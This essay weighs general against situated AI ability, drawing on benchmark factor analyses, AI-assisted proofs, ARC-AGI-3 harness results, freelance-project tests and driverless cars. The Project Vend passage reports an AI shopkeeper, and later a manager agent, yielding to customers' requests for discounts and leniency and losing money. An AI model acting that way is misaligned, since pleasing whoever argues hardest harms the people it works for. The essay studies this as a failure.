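Suppose the hospital's assistant finds the right nurse for Friday night. If its ability is general, it should also do well on other wards and at quite different tasks, such as reading scans or answering letters. Systems that beat it at one task should tend to beat it at the others, and success at familiar work should carry over to unfamiliar work. If its ability instead depends on circumstances, its results should change when someone rearranges its tools, the information it receives or the people who help it.

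Both predictions can be true at once. A good surgeon will outperform a poor one in most hospitals and still do worse than usual with unfamiliar instruments. The important question is how large each effect is. Neither prediction follows from Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives a total score to any mixture of strengths and weaknesses. The predictions come from people who say that a particular system is generally intelligent and from people who doubt it.

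### A common factor in test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis is the family of methods that grew out of this idea. It looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among many tests. A close relative, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one test-taker to another, and reports how much of the total variation this sum captures. If K tests all correlate with each other to the same degree r, the share is

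(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The share is 20% for five unrelated tests and 100% for five perfectly correlated tests. For people it is usually between 40% and 60%.

The share is higher for language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Across a partly different set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

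A common factor in test scores may not reflect a common ability. If someone gave tests of reading, arithmetic and running to children aged five to fifteen, all the scores would rise together, because older children are better at nearly everything. Language models' scores may rise together for a similar reason, since later models are usually larger and trained on more text. We can check for this by calculating how much correlation would remain among models of the same size. If two tests correlate r with each other and each correlates s with size, the remaining correlation is (r − s²) / (1 − s²). Krakauer's average correlation is 0.82. If each test also correlated 0.9 with size, a figure invented for illustration, only (0.82 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.05, would remain.

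Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in each model. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fitted the results better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. A common factor could also arise because most developers train on much the same web text, or because they work to improve their scores on the same well-known tests.

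I don't think the influence of size refutes the case for generality. If making a network larger improves its law, chemistry and programming together, then what it gains is useful in many fields, unlike a collection of unrelated tricks. Ilić and Gignac raise a different doubt when they ask in their subtitle whether the factor indicates intelligence or achievement. A pupil who has attended a good school for twelve years will do well in most exams, but the results won't show how fast that pupil would learn a subject the school never taught.

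The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. These newer models seemed to improve more in mathematics than in recall. But the later group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

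Even a perfect common factor would not show how uneven each system's abilities are. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it would miss a gap that every model in the sample shared. If none of them could store a new long-term memory, they would all score zero on a memory test, and the test would drop out of the calculation because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything.

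### Proofs of long-open problems

A proof of an open problem is better evidence than an exam score in one respect, because nobody could have put the answer in the training data. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around.

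A month later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the proof and confirmed that every step was valid.

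These results support generality partly because of the kind of model that produced them. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in a plane, OpenAI stressed that it was a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built it a harness for searching through proof strategies. Its successors' results also cover a wide range of topics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes several results on networks of points and lines that have little to do with waves or primes.

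People still contributed a good deal. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began the search with an easier kind of mathematics, then steered it towards an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on its September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumours that two comparable problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had also pursued a direction it learned of from work he and Alpöge were doing.

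Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thinks the obstacle is often just that nobody has asked a model the right question. One of the ten results showed that a certain kind of infinite group exists, and two models already on the market then proved the same thing in ordinary chat windows. I would credit that ability to the models, although a defender of the situated account can point out that it stayed hidden until a person picked the problem. Knowing which question to ask is also part of a mathematician's work, and people supplied much of that here.

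*ARC-AGI-3* proposes that current models can automate work wherever they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, but a hospital rota can be checked exactly only for working hours, not for whether the staff will find it fair. Ability can also be uneven within mathematics. Claude could help find a valid and enormously long Riemann proof but could not yet explain it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

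### A museum of everything

All these tests share a limitation that Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of sorted objects, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

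The paper criticizes benchmarks such as ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers had come to treat as a measure of progress in machine vision as a whole. Any such collection is finite, and somebody chose its contents. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. Raji and colleagues accept testing whether a program can tell a beagle from a basset hound, but they object to calling the result a measure of sight in general. They recommend tests with a stated, limited purpose, together with close study of the errors.

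Inferring general ability from a sample depends on knowing which abilities go together. A defender of general intelligence can point out that we always infer from samples, as when a driving examiner licenses someone for life after watching half an hour of driving. But the examiner knows a lot about how people's abilities are related, for example that most people who can park and merge safely can also cope with a wet road. We know much less about which abilities go together in a language model, and correlations among benchmark scores cover only the tasks chosen for the benchmarks.

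Training can also make a sample less informative. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the model used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen many similar puzzles. A developer can generate and train on millions of similar ones, so keeping the test questions secret is no longer enough.

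The objection applies to every newer test, though designers have tried to respond to it. Some try to make each task unlike anything the system has encountered. Others use whole jobs from the labour market as tasks, or put a system to work and observe what goes wrong.

### Games that nobody has explained

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether ability carries over by using unfamiliar games. Of its 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They also checked each pair of games for novelty by comparing program lengths, an idea also used in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If a single program that solved both games was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably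 too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it without help. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of moves among people who finished, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number finished. A system's score is roughly (h/a)², where a is the number of moves it needs, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores about 25%. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

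Leading models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The table gives later models' scores, from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Faisal. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the provider's adapter also keeps the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
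|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning (September) | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning (September) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | No score reported |

The harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 60 percentage points at medium reasoning, with the same network and games. More reasoning partly made up for the missing memory in the standard harness, raising the score by 24 points, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. ARC Prize also found that the medium run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $48,000 without it, because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

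Whether this counts against generality depends on what the help contains. The adapter contains no hints about the games. It gives a model something any learner needs, and it helped across nearly the whole set. Help designed around particular games does not transfer this way. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, which seems right, since much of the intelligence they display comes from their designers.

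The annual competition shows how much designers can add. Frieder's system ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. That is above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, though on a different set of games. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices rather than any single component. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Faisal, a network with only 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. The network is far smaller than a leading language model, so a narrow system can evidently earn a fair part of the marks on a test meant for general ability.

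GPT-6 Astra's result is much harder to explain as narrow skill. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and worked out its own shorthand for each game's rules. Still, nothing in these games happens between moves, and every level has a solution that somebody designed. The foundation is now preparing a successor benchmark that will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

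### Whole projects and a small shop

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The median project had taken a person about eleven and a half hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Some agents worked in their makers' own products and others in general harnesses for running code or operating a computer. The human baseline was the freelancer's finished work, and an agent succeeded only if a reasonable client would have accepted its version as at least as good.

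The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it got full marks at the time on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of mathematics and writing. Its success on short, well-defined questions did not carry over to complete jobs. These figures are more than a year old, so they don't show what current agents can do.

These results are also less damning than they look, because a project fails if any essential part of it fails. In Epoch AI's tests of its own work in late 2026, the leading models met 65% of the requirements. If a project has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. If the chance rises to 90%, it will complete 35% of projects, and at 99% it will complete 90%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the actual completion rate would rise less steeply.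 Even so, a steady improvement in general ability could produce almost no increase in completed projects for a long time, then a sudden one.

Running a shop is ongoing work, with no finished piece to hand in. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with the company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. It easily found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one.

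The model had the knowledge to avoid all of these errors. It could have explained what a profit margin is, for example. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please, a habit that is useful in an assistant but harmful when running a shop. An ability can therefore fail to carry over because the model brings a habit from one setting into another where it causes mistakes.

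In a follow-up later that year, the shop mostly made money. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given them better records of stock and costs. It also required them to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which it considered one of the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as the shopkeeper's manager, helped much less because it approved most requests for leniency. The shop's improvement is hard to interpret because Anthropic changed the model, the information and the procedures together. No person ran the shop under the same conditions, so nobody knows how much a competent human would have earned.

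### Driverless cars and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. No benchmark provides nearly as strong evidence that a system can cope with an open environment, where other people constantly do unexpected things.

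In November, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Human drivers may never have seen that arrangement of cones and patrol cars either, but nearly all of them would understand that the police wanted them to stop.

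The two findings are compatible because a safety record is an average, and common situations dominate an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is unusual in a way that makes the cars 100 times as dangerous as a typical human driver is overall. Those miles would raise the cars' relative risk only from 0.18 to 0.19, so the cars would still have 81% fewer injury crashes. Similarly, an agent can score high on the universal measure despite failing disastrously in an environment with little weight. A passenger deciding whether to take a ride should care mainly about the average. A regulator also has to consider that every car runs the same software, so one mistake can affect a whole fleet on the same night.

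These cars only drive, so the case provides little evidence about human-range generality. It does show that a system can be competent across much of one activity and still fail in a place that people find easy.

### Better models, better information or a rearranged setting

When a system fails in use, engineers can improve the model, give it better information, or change the place where it works. The change that succeeds is evidence about where the ability was missing. If a better model succeeds in the same surroundings, the ability belongs largely to the system, as proponents of general intelligence would expect. If the old model succeeds once it has the right facts or can remember its own reasoning, it already had the ability but lacked access to the information it needed. The situated account predicts such cases, though the universal account can also represent them. If the system succeeds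 only after people rearrange the building, the rules or their own work, the ability depends partly on the surroundings, which supports the situated account most directly.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to separating the model's contribution from that of its circumstances. With only a bare harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, so better models made a large difference. With the model held fixed, better memory added between 25 and 60 points. These gains also overlap. Memory helped GPT-6 Astra much more at medium reasoning than at maximum, so the share of success credited to the model depends on the settings. Chollet, as quoted by The Decoder, accepts providers using different settings as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

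The boundary between a model and its surroundings also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to a language model. OpenAI later trained it into its o1 model. In 2022 an observer would have counted this reasoning as help from the surroundings, but it now counts as part of the model's ability. This shift favours the general account over the long run, but only for help that is useful nearly everywhere. Nobody can build local facts into a model, such as when the night nurse on one ward has to collect a child.

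All three remedies are available for Waymo. Engineers could train the cars to recognise an improvised closure, road authorities could notify them of each one, or regulators could keep them off freeways, as California did. Keeping the cars off freeways works immediately but gives no evidence of whether they can drive there. Similarly, a hospital could redesign a ward around its assistant, with standard forms and a clerk to type in what the nurses notice. The assistant may then do excellent work, but its record will be a guide only for hospitals that make the same changes.
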